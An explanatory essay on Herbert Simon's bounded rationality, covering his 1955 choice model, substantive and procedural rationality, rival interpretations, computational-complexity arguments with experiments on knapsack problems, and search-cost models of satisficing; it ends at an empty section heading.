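# Herbert Simon's bounded rationality and its rival interpretations

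## What Simon proposed and why it has several readings

Bounded rationality is Herbert Simon's name for rational choice by agents with limited knowledge and computing capacity, in the environments they live in. Simon (1916–2001) was an American economist and psychologist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He developed the idea in the mid-1950s to replace the perfectly informed, perfectly calculating decision maker of economic theory. The phrase dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

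Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have since developed the idea in conflicting directions. On one theory of bounded rationality, a shopper who buys the first acceptable coat and goes home has sensibly saved the time and effort of searching further. On another, the shopper has used a rule that suits the way shops are stocked. On a third, the shopper has simply fallen short of the best choice. Defenders of all three theories cite Simon, and each can find passages that support their view.

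### The agent Simon wanted to replace

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the standard theory with two gambles. Gamble A wins €20 or loses €10, each with probability ½. Gamble B has the same two outcomes, but the loss has probability ⅔. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the agent values every euro equally, A scores ½ × 20 + ½ × (−10) = 5 and B scores ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × (−10) = 0, so the agent takes A. In general, a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the expected utility

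V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u is the agent's own scale of value. That scale need not follow money. Someone for whom losing €10 would be a small disaster might put the loss at −30 and the win at 20. Gamble A then scores −5, B does worse still, and this person should decline both.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem behind the formula in 1944. It applies to an agent whose preferences among gambles meet three conditions. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Second, if gamble Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Third, mixing another gamble into both P and Q, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If these conditions hold, there is a utility scale u on which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not explain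 how a living creature would come to have such orderly preferences or how it would calculate expected utilities.

Simon used the term global rationality for choice of the best option by an agent who knows all options, their consequences and its own complete preferences. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he examined what this requires. The agent must know every option and, for each one, the set of outcomes that might follow, described exactly enough that nothing unforeseen can happen. It needs a value for every outcome, and the values must form a complete order, so that a person choosing between two jobs can compare salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige on a single scale. To maximize expected utility, it also needs the probability of each outcome. It must then use this information to calculate which option is best.

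Other classical rules of choice require somewhat less of the agent. Under the max-min rule, the agent picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gambles A and B rank equally under this rule because it doesn't use probabilities and the worst outcome of each is a €10 loss. But the agent must still know every outcome and its value.

Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He granted that introspection could not settle the matter, since the unconscious might be a better decision maker than the conscious mind. He said his own assumptions about how people choose came from "casual empiricism", meaning ordinary acquaintance with human behaviour. This was weak evidence for a psychological claim, but it was enough to shift the burden of proof, because economists had no evidence about the process of choice either.

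### The task as Simon stated it in 1955

Near the start of the same paper, Simon set out the task of replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with rational behaviour that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms, including people, actually have "in the kinds of environments in which such organisms exist".

The sentence refers to access to information, computing capacity and the environment. Access to information covers what an agent knows, or can find out, about its options and their consequences. Computing capacity covers what the agent can work out from what it knows. An agent can easily lack one without lacking the other. A chess player sees the whole board and knows every rule but still cannot compute the best move. A shopper who doesn't know what the next shop charges could easily compare the two prices if both were available. The environment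 determines how much either shortage matters. For example, not knowing other shops' prices matters little where all shops charge about the same. Later readings of bounded rationality differ largely in which of the three they put first.

Simon did not give the three equal space. He wrote that one could begin with the choosing organism or with its environment. He began with the organism and left the environment to a sequel, published in 1956, about a simple creature foraging for food. He also did not separate organism and environment sharply. He remarked that an agent's state of information is as much a feature of the agent as of its environment, and that part of what a theorist treats as "the environment" may lie "within the skin" of the organism. An animal's top speed, for example, restricts what it can do much as a river or a cliff would, and a limit on computation can likewise be a given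 in a problem of choice.

If limits are constraints, an economist can look for the best choice within them. Simon anticipated this, writing that if the pay-offs of a choice and the costs of finding alternatives were both measurable, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence in searching. He objected that the organism does not generally know those costs, and that this ignorance is what makes less global models useful. Yet in the next paragraph he called the two viewpoints neither completely different nor antithetical, since an organism might adjust its own standards in a way that is rational at a higher level. Readers who want an optimizer working within limits and readers who want an alternative to optimizing can therefore both quote the same page.

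It was also unclear what kind of theory Simon was proposing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a descriptive theory (what people decide), a prescriptive one (what people with their actual abilities ought to decide) and a normative one (the standard by which to evaluate a decision). The last two differ in arithmetic, where the axioms for the natural numbers supply the standard but nobody teaches children to add by reciting them. Simon said in 1955 that his definitions might have normative as well as descriptive value, but according to the Encyclopedia, in his early writings he did not give up expected utility as the standard of rational choice. Someone can therefore accept bounded rationality as a description of people and still evaluate their decisions by expected utility.

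### Substantive and procedural rationality

Two decades later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two kinds of rationality, which makes the target of his criticism clearer. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals and circumstances. Once the goals are fixed, the environment alone determines which behaviour is rational. Simon's example is the cheapest adequate diet. Given the required amounts of protein, vitamins and minerals, a range for calories, and the price and composition of each food, a standard mathematical technique called linear programming can find that diet. A person who eats it is substantively rational, whether they arrived at it by calculation, habit or luck. An economist who assumes substantive rationality can therefore deduce behaviour from goals and circumstances without any psychology. In Simon's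 view, this explained why the two disciplines had so little to do with each other.

Procedural rationality is the appropriateness of the process by which a choice is reached. For the diet problem, this means studying the method for finding the diet and how much work it takes for a system that needs time for every addition and multiplication. Some methods take too much work to carry out. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities could find it by checking every route, but with even a few dozen cities no computer could get through them all. For problems of this type, Simon wanted a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. He pointed out that such a theory shifts attention from the result to the procedure and also settles for a good solution instead of the best one.

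Procedural rationality does not rule out optimizing as a tool. Simon and three colleagues designed a rule for setting a factory's level of production in each period. They did not believe that real costs were quadratic, but they assumed so because it made the optimum quick to compute and meant that the firm had to forecast only average values. The rule was optimal in the model, but they expected only that it would give good decisions in the factory.

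An experiment that Simon reports shows how much the two standards can differ. People watch a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are of one kind and try to predict the next, with a reward for each success. Always naming the more common symbol would be right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody does that. People name each symbol about as often as it occurs, so they are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. By the substantive standard, this is clearly a mistake. By the procedural standard, it is easier to defend, because the subjects behaved as if the sequence had a pattern and tried to extend it, which is a reasonable method for many sequences outside a laboratory, though a poor one for this sequence.

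The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes procedural rationality as managing the trade-off between the quality of a decision and the resources used to make it. Simon's definition is broader: it requires "appropriate deliberation" but does not say that the agent, or the theorist, must weigh the benefits of deliberation against the resources it uses. The narrower wording makes bounded rationality look more like an optimization problem.

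### The two blades and Petracca's versions of Simon

Simon's best-known image for his position is a pair of scissors, from *Human Problem Solving*, his 1972 book with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Newell and Simon wrote that, just as scissors need two blades to cut paper, a theory of thinking cannot predict behaviour unless it analyses both the structure of the task environment and the limits on how well the thinker can adapt to the task. For example, someone multiplying in their head will get 20 × 30 right but often miss 27 × 43. Predicting those errors requires a description of both the person's memory and the sums.

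The comparison does not specify how the blades relate. Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, observe that most theorists treated the external costs of information as unrelated to the mental limits on memory and speed. Todd and Gigerenzer think the blades must fit each other, because evolution and learning can shape a mind to exploit the regularities around it. Newell and Simon's sentence is compatible with either view, since it is about what a theory must analyse in order to predict.

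Enrico Petracca (2015), in *A tale of paradigm clash*, argues that Simon himself used two versions of bounded rationality. The wide version is that of the scissors, in which mind and task environment complete each other. The narrow version leaves out the environment and treats people simply as information processors with limited knowledge and computing capacity. Simon tended towards the narrow version when he dealt with professional economists, and on Petracca's account this version entered economics and became an amendment to the existing theory of rational choice. Among Simon's heirs, Petracca places Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who catalogued systematic errors of judgment in their work on heuristics and biases, with the narrow version, and Gigerenzer with the wide one.

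The publishing history fits this account reasonably well. The 1955 paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and dealt with the organism, while the sequel on the environment appeared in a psychology journal. An economist who read only the first would have learned a good deal about limited minds but little about the environment, which Simon mostly left for later. But the sentence that states the first paper's task also mentions the environment, so economists cannot have missed the wide version because it went unmentioned. How the account classifies Simon's heirs is more open to dispute. Kahneman and Tversky described their results as consistent with Simon's conception, but Petracca acknowledges that other scholars doubt this, since Simon did not regard himself as a theorist of the narrow kind.

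In *A double-edged metaphor*, Petracca (2024) revised the count to three: an adaptive version that joins the blades, one driven by cognition, and one driven by the environment. He offered a reason for this pattern in a notice from the KLI, the institute where he was a fellow (*New Publication (invited book chapter): A double-edged metaphor*, 2024). His hypothesis, which he supports by close reading of Simon's texts, is that Simon habitually thought of complex things as assemblies of nearly independent modules. On this account, followers could study cognition or the environment more or less alone and call the result Simonian with some justification.

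### The readings

The main readings differ in which part of the 1955 statement they stress. The search-cost reading stresses information. On this reading, satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it, is the best stopping rule once the cost of searching further is counted.

Several readings focus on the agent's limited computing capacity. On the computational reading, bounded rationality is mainly about problems too large for the agent to compute. On the resource-rational reading, a rational agent runs the best procedure its limited machinery allows. On the error reading, the bounds appear as systematic departures from the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. In his psychology, Simon also adopted cognitivism, the theory that thinking is the processing of internal symbols, as in a computer program. In 1993 he defended it against advocates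 of situated action, who hold that intelligent behaviour arises from interaction with surroundings and that internal symbols alone cannot explain it.

On the ecological reading, a procedure is rational to the extent that it fits the structure of the environment where the agent uses it.

Todd and Gigerenzer divide the field differently, into three interpretations: optimization under constraints, irrationality, and ecological rationality. Optimization under constraints means finding the best choice or policy given the costs and limits of information and thought, so it includes the search-cost reading and most forms of the resource-rational one. They don't treat the computational reading as a separate interpretation. Instead, they use Simon's point that some problems are too hard to optimize as an objection to optimization under constraints.

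Todd and Gigerenzer's classification also differs from Petracca's. They place the economists' version under the world, because search costs are mostly facts about the world, whereas Petracca places what economics absorbed under the mind. Petracca also reports a finer division by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, who sorts models by whether they start from axioms or from observed facts, whether their agents optimize or satisfice, whether their parameters are fixed or free, and whether they draw on psychological theory. Till Grüne-Yanoff, Caterina Marchionni and Ivan Moscati, in *Introduction* (2014), likewise found that those who model bounded rationality use a wide range of methods.

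Todd and Gigerenzer write that Simon decried the first of their three interpretations and sometimes endorsed the second, as in 1947, when he described behaviour as determined by the "irrational and nonrational elements" that bound the area of rationality. They present the third, of which they are the leading advocates, as following his original conception. Their claim about the first is stronger than his 1955 paper supports, because there he declined to call the search for an optimum within limits antithetical to his own approach.

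## Bounded rationality as a limit on computation

The computational reading is based on one phrase in Simon's 1955 paper, the "computational capacities" of real organisms. The usual example is a chess player who sees the whole board but cannot compute the best move. Simon also used chess as an example when he set out his model.

### The choice model of 1955

Simon began with the elements that his model shares with the classical ones. The agent has a set A of options but considers only a smaller set A′ of them. The possible outcomes form a set S, and each outcome s has a pay-off V(s). Each option a has a set of outcomes Sₐ, any of which might follow if the agent takes it. The agent may also know the probability of each outcome in Sₐ.

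For example, a traveller has a flight to catch. A includes the train, a taxi, the bus and a lift from a neighbour, but the traveller thinks only of the train and the taxi, which make up A′. Arriving early has a pay-off of 10, arriving just in time has a pay-off of 8, and missing the flight has a pay-off of 0. The train arrives early nine times in ten and otherwise breaks down, so that the traveller misses the flight. The taxi always arrives just in time.

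Simon listed three classical rules for such a choice. The certainty rule applies when each option has a single known outcome, and the agent takes the option with the highest pay-off. A traveller who assumes the train will run takes the train. Under the probabilistic rule, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is again the train, at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 against 8 for the taxi. Under the max-min rule, the agent takes the option whose worst outcome is best, which is the taxi, at 8 against 0 for the train.

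A person can apply any of these rules in a few seconds when there are two options and three outcomes. In chess, the set Sₐ for a single move contains every position that could arise from it, too many for any player to examine.

### Coarser pay-offs and shorter searches

Simon's first simplification was to let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, or three, such as win, draw and lose. The agent first looks for a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes, then for an option whose possible outcomes all lie in S′. If the traveller cares only about catching the flight, S′ consists of arriving early and arriving just in time. The taxi qualifies, but the train doesn't, because it might break down. The traveller doesn't have to decide how much better early is than just in time, or find out how often trains break down.

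This choice differs from the one that maximizes expected utility. Simon's rule accepts only options that cannot turn out badly, so it is about as cautious as max-min, and in a riskier world there might be no option that passes. Simon admitted that the procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. If there are several, the agent takes the first one it finds.

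The coarse scale also loses information. Someone who would be satisfied with $15,000 for a house surely prefers $25,000 to $16,000, but the scale rates both offers as satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both at once, and that a scale with a single step is a fair approximation when value climbs steeply at first and then levels off. The same approach works for goals that have no common measure. A person comparing jobs can set a minimum for salary and another for climate, and look for a job that meets both, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

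The second simplification concerns the agent's knowledge of which outcomes each option could lead to. At first, the agent may know too little to rule out any outcome for any option. With a two-valued pay-off, it can choose without learning the possible outcomes of every option. It picks out some satisfactory outcomes, gathers information only about the options that might lead to them, and looks for one that can lead only to those outcomes. Once it finds such an option, more information cannot improve the choice, at least on the two-valued scale.

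Simon thought chess players do something like this in the middle game and endgame. At the 20th move, White has in mind some clearly won positions that might arise by the 30th. A move looks promising if it leads to one of them when Black replies in a certain way. White then considers Black's other replies. If any of them spoils the win, White drops the move and considers another.

Simon tested how much work this saves on two middle-game chess positions. With roughly 32 legal moves at every turn, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, has about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Using his procedure, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. The trial was rough, and he did not report how many good moves the shorter search missed. But in 1976 he pointed to Adriaan de Groot's studies of expert players, who seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving.

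The reduction in search depends partly on the game, because a player must be able to recognize a good share of the won positions on sight. If most of them looked unclear, White would have to keep searching from each one, and the number of lines would soon become unmanageable again.

### Feasible plans and optimal plans

Simon compared his procedure with the distinction between feasible and optimal plans in linear programming. A linear program consists of constraints, written as inequalities, and a quantity to maximize. In his example, a mobilization plan must stay within a country's work force and steel-making capacity. A plan that does so is feasible, and the feasible plan with the highest pay-off is optimal. Planners who require only that the pay-off exceed some amount can add this as another inequality. They can then stop when they find a plan that satisfies every inequality, without checking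 whether a better one exists.

The comparison between testing a target and finding the optimum only partly supports Simon. Planners who can test any target can also find the optimum by raising the target when a test succeeds, lowering it when a test fails, and halving the remaining range each time. Twenty tests narrow a range of a million dollars to about one dollar. So if every target is easy to test, optimizing is easy too, as it is in linear programming. Where optimizing is very hard, some targets must also be hard to test, and these tend to be close to the optimum. Satisficing therefore saves much work only if the target is some way below the optimum. Simon did specify that the required pay-off be set "reasonably".

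### Tractable and NP-hard problems

Computer scientists have since defined precisely what makes a problem too large to compute. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) use these definitions to argue that nobody could satisfy the axioms of expected utility in most real decisions. Let n be the size of a problem's input, such as the number of cities a travelling salesman must visit. A problem is tractable if some procedure solves every case of size n in at most k × nᶜ steps, where k and c are fixed numbers. Mathematicians call this polynomial growth. If k = 1 and c = 2, a problem of size 30 takes 900 steps and one of size 60 takes 3,600. A procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about a billion for size 30 and about a billion billion for size 60.

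The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of a "yes" can be checked quickly. "Is there a round trip of under 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast procedure for it would provide fast procedures for all of them. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally assume that no fast procedure for NP-hard problems exists. Claims that an NP-hard problem is intractable depend on this assumption, which is written P ≠ NP.

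Reasoning with probabilities raises the same difficulty. Suppose a doctor wants to reason about 30 yes-or-no facts, such as symptoms and diseases, that may depend on one another in any way. A full table needs a probability for every combination of answers, or 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries. Reading one entry per second would take 34 years, and adding a 31st fact would double the number of entries.

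The table may have a shorter description, so its size alone doesn't prove that the reasoning is hard. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a diagram called a Bayesian network can store the same information in at most 240 numbers. But Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that drawing exact conclusions from such networks is NP-hard, as Liu (2026) recounts in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*.

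### The tractable cognition thesis

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij drew on these results to argue in *Tractable Cognition* (2003) that "only tractably computable functions describe cognitive systems". People are physical systems with limited time and memory, so they cannot be computing functions that would take them centuries. This thesis can rule out psychological theories. If a psychologist proposes that people form beliefs by finding the most probable explanation of all their evidence, and that task is NP-hard, the proposal cannot be true of people as it stands. The psychologist must either change the function or restrict the inputs.

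The best-known version of the thesis counts a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), several theorists of the 1980s and 1990s used this version explicitly as a guide, and many cognitive psychologists rely on it without saying so. Van Rooij considers it too strict, because some NP-hard problems become manageable when one feature of the input is small, even if the rest is large. Suppose a procedure needs 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the number of facts and k is the number of them that conflict. With 1,000 facts and five conflicts, it takes 32,000 steps, whereas no machine could carry out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Problems of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable, and van Rooij's revised thesis limits human capacities to them. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) adds the condition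 that the feature must be one that "can be assumed to be small in practice".

The revision explains how people can plan, reason about causes and work out what others believe quickly every day, even though all three lead to NP-hard problems when stated in general form. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) adopts van Rooij's explanation that people work only within tractable parts of the general problem. This makes the thesis more plausible but also harder to refute, because when a theory turns out to be intractable, its defender can look for some feature of the problem that might be small. That defence is credible only if the feature is small in the situations where people succeed, and if people start to fail when it grows.

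### Experiments on problem difficulty

The mathematics of computational complexity does not guarantee that problems that are hard for computers are also hard for people. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested whether they are, using the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The task is to choose, from items with different values and weights, the set with the greatest total value that stays within a weight limit.

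Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with ten items and a weight limit of 265. A natural method, the greedy algorithm, packs items in order of value per unit of weight. It packs five items worth 322, which leaves 42 units of weight, one too few for the lightest remaining item. The best set contains three items, weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375. Murawski and Bossaerts measured difficulty by the number of items that one must fix by trial before the greedy method completes the best set, which is three in this example. With only two of the right items in place, the greedy method would add a small item with high value for its weight and leave no room for the third.

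Twenty people attempted eight knapsack problems twice each. They had four minutes per attempt and earned up to $4, depending on how close they came to the best value. They found the best set of items in 37.4 per cent of attempts, compared with about 10 per cent expected from random search. Success fell from about 77 per cent on problems that the greedy method solves unaided to about 7 per cent on those it solves only after four items have been fixed. An earlier study of 124 people with the same problems had found a similar decline. Among those who found the best set at the first attempt, 31.2 per cent missed it at the second, which suggests that they hadn't recognized it as the best. This fits the theory, since adding up a set's value is easy but making sure that no other set has more is hard.

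Participants also kept searching long after their results had stopped improving, though they almost always stopped before the time ran out. Murawski and Bossaerts take this as evidence that people neither weigh further effort against further gain nor stop on reaching an aspiration level, the level that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes. The second conclusion is doubtful, because in Simon's model the aspiration level falls when search goes badly. People whose standards were slowly falling would also search for a while without improvement and then stop.

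The measure of difficulty in this experiment depends on one particular solution method. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) used measures that don't, and they asked participants Simon's kind of question, whether a given target can be met. One group of 24 people judged whether logical formulas could be made true, and another group of 23 judged whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length. The researchers compared these results with earlier ones on knapsack problems with six items. Average accuracy was between 83 and 87 per cent in all three tasks, and people made more mistakes when the target was close to the best attainable value. The target's distance from that value accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy among the route problems, 47 per cent among the knapsack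 problems and 17 per cent among the formulas. Setting a target therefore seems to save people work if it is undemanding, but little if it is near the optimum.

In a later experiment, reported in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) scanned the brains of 20 people while each made 56 knapsack decisions. Average accuracy was 78 per cent and was again lower on the computationally hard problems. Accuracy was no different when the right answer was "yes" than when it was "no", although a "yes" is much easier to prove. The researchers had expected this, because the difficulty of proving an answer is distinct from the difficulty of finding it.

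These experiments support the claim that the features that make a problem take a computer more work also make it difficult for a person. They don't show that people are limited by exponential growth, since a knapsack problem with six items has only 64 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. But in a 2026 study of chess, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, players' slower moves tended to be worse, even after the researchers allowed for time pressure, the number of positions an engine had to search, and the gap between the best move and the second best. Players apparently found some positions difficult for reasons that the engine's workload doesn't capture.

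### Worst cases and approximations

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns its worst cases. It implies that any fast procedure will fail on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Tractability is also defined by how running time grows with input size, so it is a poor guide to small problems. As Liu points out, a polynomial procedure can be too slow to use, while an exponential one may be fast enough on small inputs.

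Van Rooij's reply is to specify the inputs for which people's success needs explaining. Another is to measure the difficulty of individual problems, as Franco and colleagues did. But they drew their problems at random from artificial distributions, and it is not clear how well these represent everyday life. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how hard typical real problems are, though many that researchers have examined turned out to be hard. The worst-case argument therefore can't show that people fail to optimize in a particular decision, but it does mean that a theorist who assumes they optimize in every decision has to justify that assumption.

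Economists traditionally reply that people need only behave as if they optimized. Bossaerts and colleagues reject this defence because someone whose choices always match the solution to an intractable problem has somehow solved it, whatever went on in their head. Their argument is sound against the claim that people always optimize, but has less force against the claim that people come close enough for the purposes of economics. Murawski and Bossaerts' participants usually missed the best set of items, yet on average they reached 97.4 per cent of its value, compared with 85.3 per cent for knapsacks filled at random. An economist could reasonably call that a success for the optimizing model.

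But many problems are as hard to approximate as to solve exactly. The knapsack problem isn't one of them, since polynomial-time procedures can get as close to the best value as one likes. Liu proves a strong result on the hardness of approximation for decisions based on evidence. For example, an investor must buy or sell after reading a company's accounts. The investor knows how the company's true condition, its bookkeeping and its audit produce the published figures, but has no table of how likely those figures are in each condition. If one action is best whatever the condition, the accounts don't matter and the choice is easy. Otherwise, on standard assumptions, no fast procedure makes the best choice in every such case.

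Settling for less than the best pay-off is of limited help. Suppose the right action pays 2 and the wrong one pays 1. An investor who always buys, without reading the accounts, is guaranteed at least half of the best expected pay-off. Liu shows that no fast deterministic procedure can guarantee more than half for every possible set of figures. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the accounts. Certain figures can appear in the good condition only if one formula can be made true, and in the bad condition only if another can. A procedure that guaranteed more than half would reveal which of the two formulas can be discarded in the search for one that can be made true. Repeating this step on smaller and smaller formulas would solve any such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are NP-hard.

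The problem becomes easier if the investor can accept an occasional bad decision. If the number of possible signals is not too large, the investor can simulate the process many times, count which figures appear in which condition, and act on the counts. With high probability, this gives results close to the best on average. Liu rightly presents the hardness results as a justification for bounded rationality. But they also show that what an agent can compute depends on the guarantee it wants, and facts about computation don't determine which guarantee a rational agent should want.

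### What the limit leaves open

A limit on computation rules out some procedures but doesn't determine which of the rest is rational. Simon noticed this in 1955, when he wrote that the approximations organisms use "may not be the best", even among those within their computing power. He proposed to study them anyway for what they reveal about possible mechanisms.

A detailed enough account of the limits may narrow the choice of strategy. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which people make a decision in stages and sometimes go back to consider what would have followed from a different earlier choice. The researchers trained artificial neural networks on the task under various restrictions. The networks behaved like people only when they had a bottleneck in parallel processing, a limited capacity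 for considering alternatives, and a noisy memory. Here the limits largely determine the strategy. But the training also pushed each network to perform as well as it could within its restrictions, so the result depends on the extra assumption that a machine runs the best program it can. Evolution might have optimized people in the same way, though Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution.

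The computational reading therefore requires rather little of a rational agent. The agent must use a procedure that it can finish with the time and memory it has, and it makes no error by missing an optimum that no such procedure would reliably find. Simon added a second requirement in 1976, when he called computational mathematics a normative theory of procedural rationality. If two procedures give equally good results, the agent should use the one that takes less work. In the ten-item knapsack problem, this rules out weighing the same set twice, but it doesn't determine how long to keep searching. One pass of the greedy method yields 322. The best of ten passes, each with a different item packed first, yields 367, and checking all 1,024 sets yields 375. A patient person with a pencil could do any of the three, so choosing among them also requires knowing what an hour of the agent's time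 is worth.

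## Satisficing as a response to the cost of search

On the search-cost reading, a shopper who buys the first acceptable coat may miss a better one in the next shop, but is right to stop if the expected gain from looking there is less than the search cost. Search theory can be used to calculate how good the coat must be to justify stopping.

### Stigler's shopper

The Chicago economist George Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, started from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, for example, 27 Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. Nobody knows all the prices in such a market, so a buyer who wants a good price has to go from dealer to dealer, which Stigler called search.

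Suppose that half the sellers of an article ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. The lowest price found averages $2.25 after two visits, $2.125 after three and $2.0625 after four, so each additional visit saves half as much as the one before. If a visit costs 10 cents, the third is worth making because it saves 12.5 cents on average, but the fourth is not because it saves only 6.25 cents. A buyer who wants ten units saves ten times as much per visit and should visit six sellers. Stigler concluded that buyers should search until the cost of one more visit equals the expected saving. He took the cost to be mainly time, which is worth more to people with larger incomes.

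Stigler's buyer chooses the number of visits in advance. A buyer who plans three visits and finds the $2 price at the first will still make two more, which cannot save anything. A buyer who decides after each visit, and stops at the first $2 price, makes two visits and spends $2.20 on average, including the cost of the visits, compared with $2.425 for a buyer who plans three.

### The reservation-price rule

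McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, worked out the best policy for an unemployed worker who decides after each offer whether to keep searching. The worker knows how wages are distributed for people with the same skills, but not which wage the next employer will offer. Each offer costs a fixed amount c to obtain.

Refusing an offer doesn't change the worker's prospects, because the next offer comes from the same distribution and costs the same, and the money already spent can't be recovered. The expected value of continuing to search, minus future search costs, is therefore the same after every refusal. If that value is r, the worker should accept any offer worth at least r and refuse the rest. Economists call r the reservation price or reservation wage.

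To find r, consider one more offer, x. It costs c. If x is above r, the worker takes it and is better off by x − r. If it is below r, the worker refuses it and is still in a position worth r. Searching on is worth exactly r only if the cost and the expected gain cancel out:

c = ∫ (x − r) φ(x) dx, taken over all offers x above r,

where φ(x) is the probability density of offers. The right-hand side is the expected excess of an offer over the acceptance level, with offers below that level counting as zero. It shrinks as r rises, so each cost has exactly one best acceptance level.

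The rule has several testable consequences. People with higher search costs should set lower standards and stop sooner. A run of poor offers should not lower anyone's standard, since it doesn't change what the next offer is likely to be. For the same reason, nobody should go back to an offer they once refused. McCall also used the rule to explain why some unemployed people stop looking for work. If searching is worth less to them than benefits and free time, their best policy is not to search.

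### Selling a house

Simon's house seller, who receives offers one at a time, can use the same rule. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $15,000 and $25,000, and each costs the seller $200 in advertising and time. An offer meets an acceptance level r with probability (25,000 − r)/10,000, and offers that meet it exceed it by (25,000 − r)/2 on average. The expected excess is the product of the two, (25,000 − r)²/20,000. This equals the $200 cost when 25,000 − r is 2,000, so the best acceptance level is $23,000.

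| Acceptance level | Chance that an offer meets it | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Cost of offers | Net proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 100% | 1 | $20,000 | $200 | $19,800 |
| $21,000 | 40% | 2.5 | $23,000 | $500 | $22,500 |
| $23,000 | 20% | 5 | $24,000 | $1,000 | $23,000 |
| $24,500 | 5% | 20 | $24,750 | $4,000 | $20,750 |

The best level, r, is by definition what the search is worth, so the net proceeds at that level equal r. Setting the level too high is the more expensive error. A seller who sets it $1,500 too high loses $2,250, while one who sets it $2,000 too low loses only $500.

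The calculation can also be reversed to find the search cost at which a given acceptance level is optimal. A level of $21,000 is optimal if each offer costs $800, and $24,500 is optimal if each costs $12.50. Any acceptance level in the range is optimal at some cost, so an economist who sees only the level, and is free to guess the cost, can describe any consistent satisficer as an optimal searcher. Testing whether the searcher is optimizing requires independent evidence about the cost, or about how the level should change when circumstances do.

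### The appendix of 1955

According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), Simon was the first to publish a model of optimal search of this kind. He had already used the house sale in a 1953 draft, but left the question of how to set the acceptance price rationally to a later paper. He answered it in an appendix to the version published in 1955.

In the appendix, the seller sets an acceptance price each day and takes the highest offer above it. Simon proved that the best price for any day equals the amount the seller can expect from keeping the house that day and acting optimally afterwards. McCall's r has the same meaning. But Simon's seller pays nothing for offers and might wait forever for a better one unless something else ends the search. Simon suggested falling prices, a high rate of interest, or a final day on which the seller accepts whatever is offered.

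If there is a final day, the seller can work backwards from it. Suppose the seller has three days and one offer arrives each day, again evenly between $15,000 and $25,000. On the third day the seller should accept any offer, and the average offer is $20,000. On the second day the seller should therefore accept $20,000 or more. Half the offers reach that level, and they average $22,500, so waiting for the second day is worth ½ × 22,500 + ½ × 20,000 = $21,250. That is the acceptance price for the first day. The acceptance price falls each day because fewer chances remain, even though the seller has learned nothing and the market is no worse.

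Simon included this optimization problem in a paper against global rationality to illustrate his remark that an organism might adjust its own standards rationally. If it does, the two-valued pay-off scale is less arbitrary than it looks.

Simon argued that the seller needs more information to set the acceptance price than to apply it. Applying it only requires comparing an offer with the price. To calculate it, the seller needs "virtually complete information as to the probability distribution of offers" for all the later days that matter. Even in the three-day example, the seller must know the odds for the second and third days before answering the first buyer. He thought that a seller without this information would settle for "a more bumbling kind of rationality". The seller would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price gradually until an offer meets it, without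 calculating probabilities.

The appendix supports the search-cost reading as an account of what the best acceptance level would be, but counts against it as an account of how people arrive at their level. Simon said the bumbling procedure was the one people find "good enough" and can carry out in a wide range of circumstances.

### A seller who knows no probabilities

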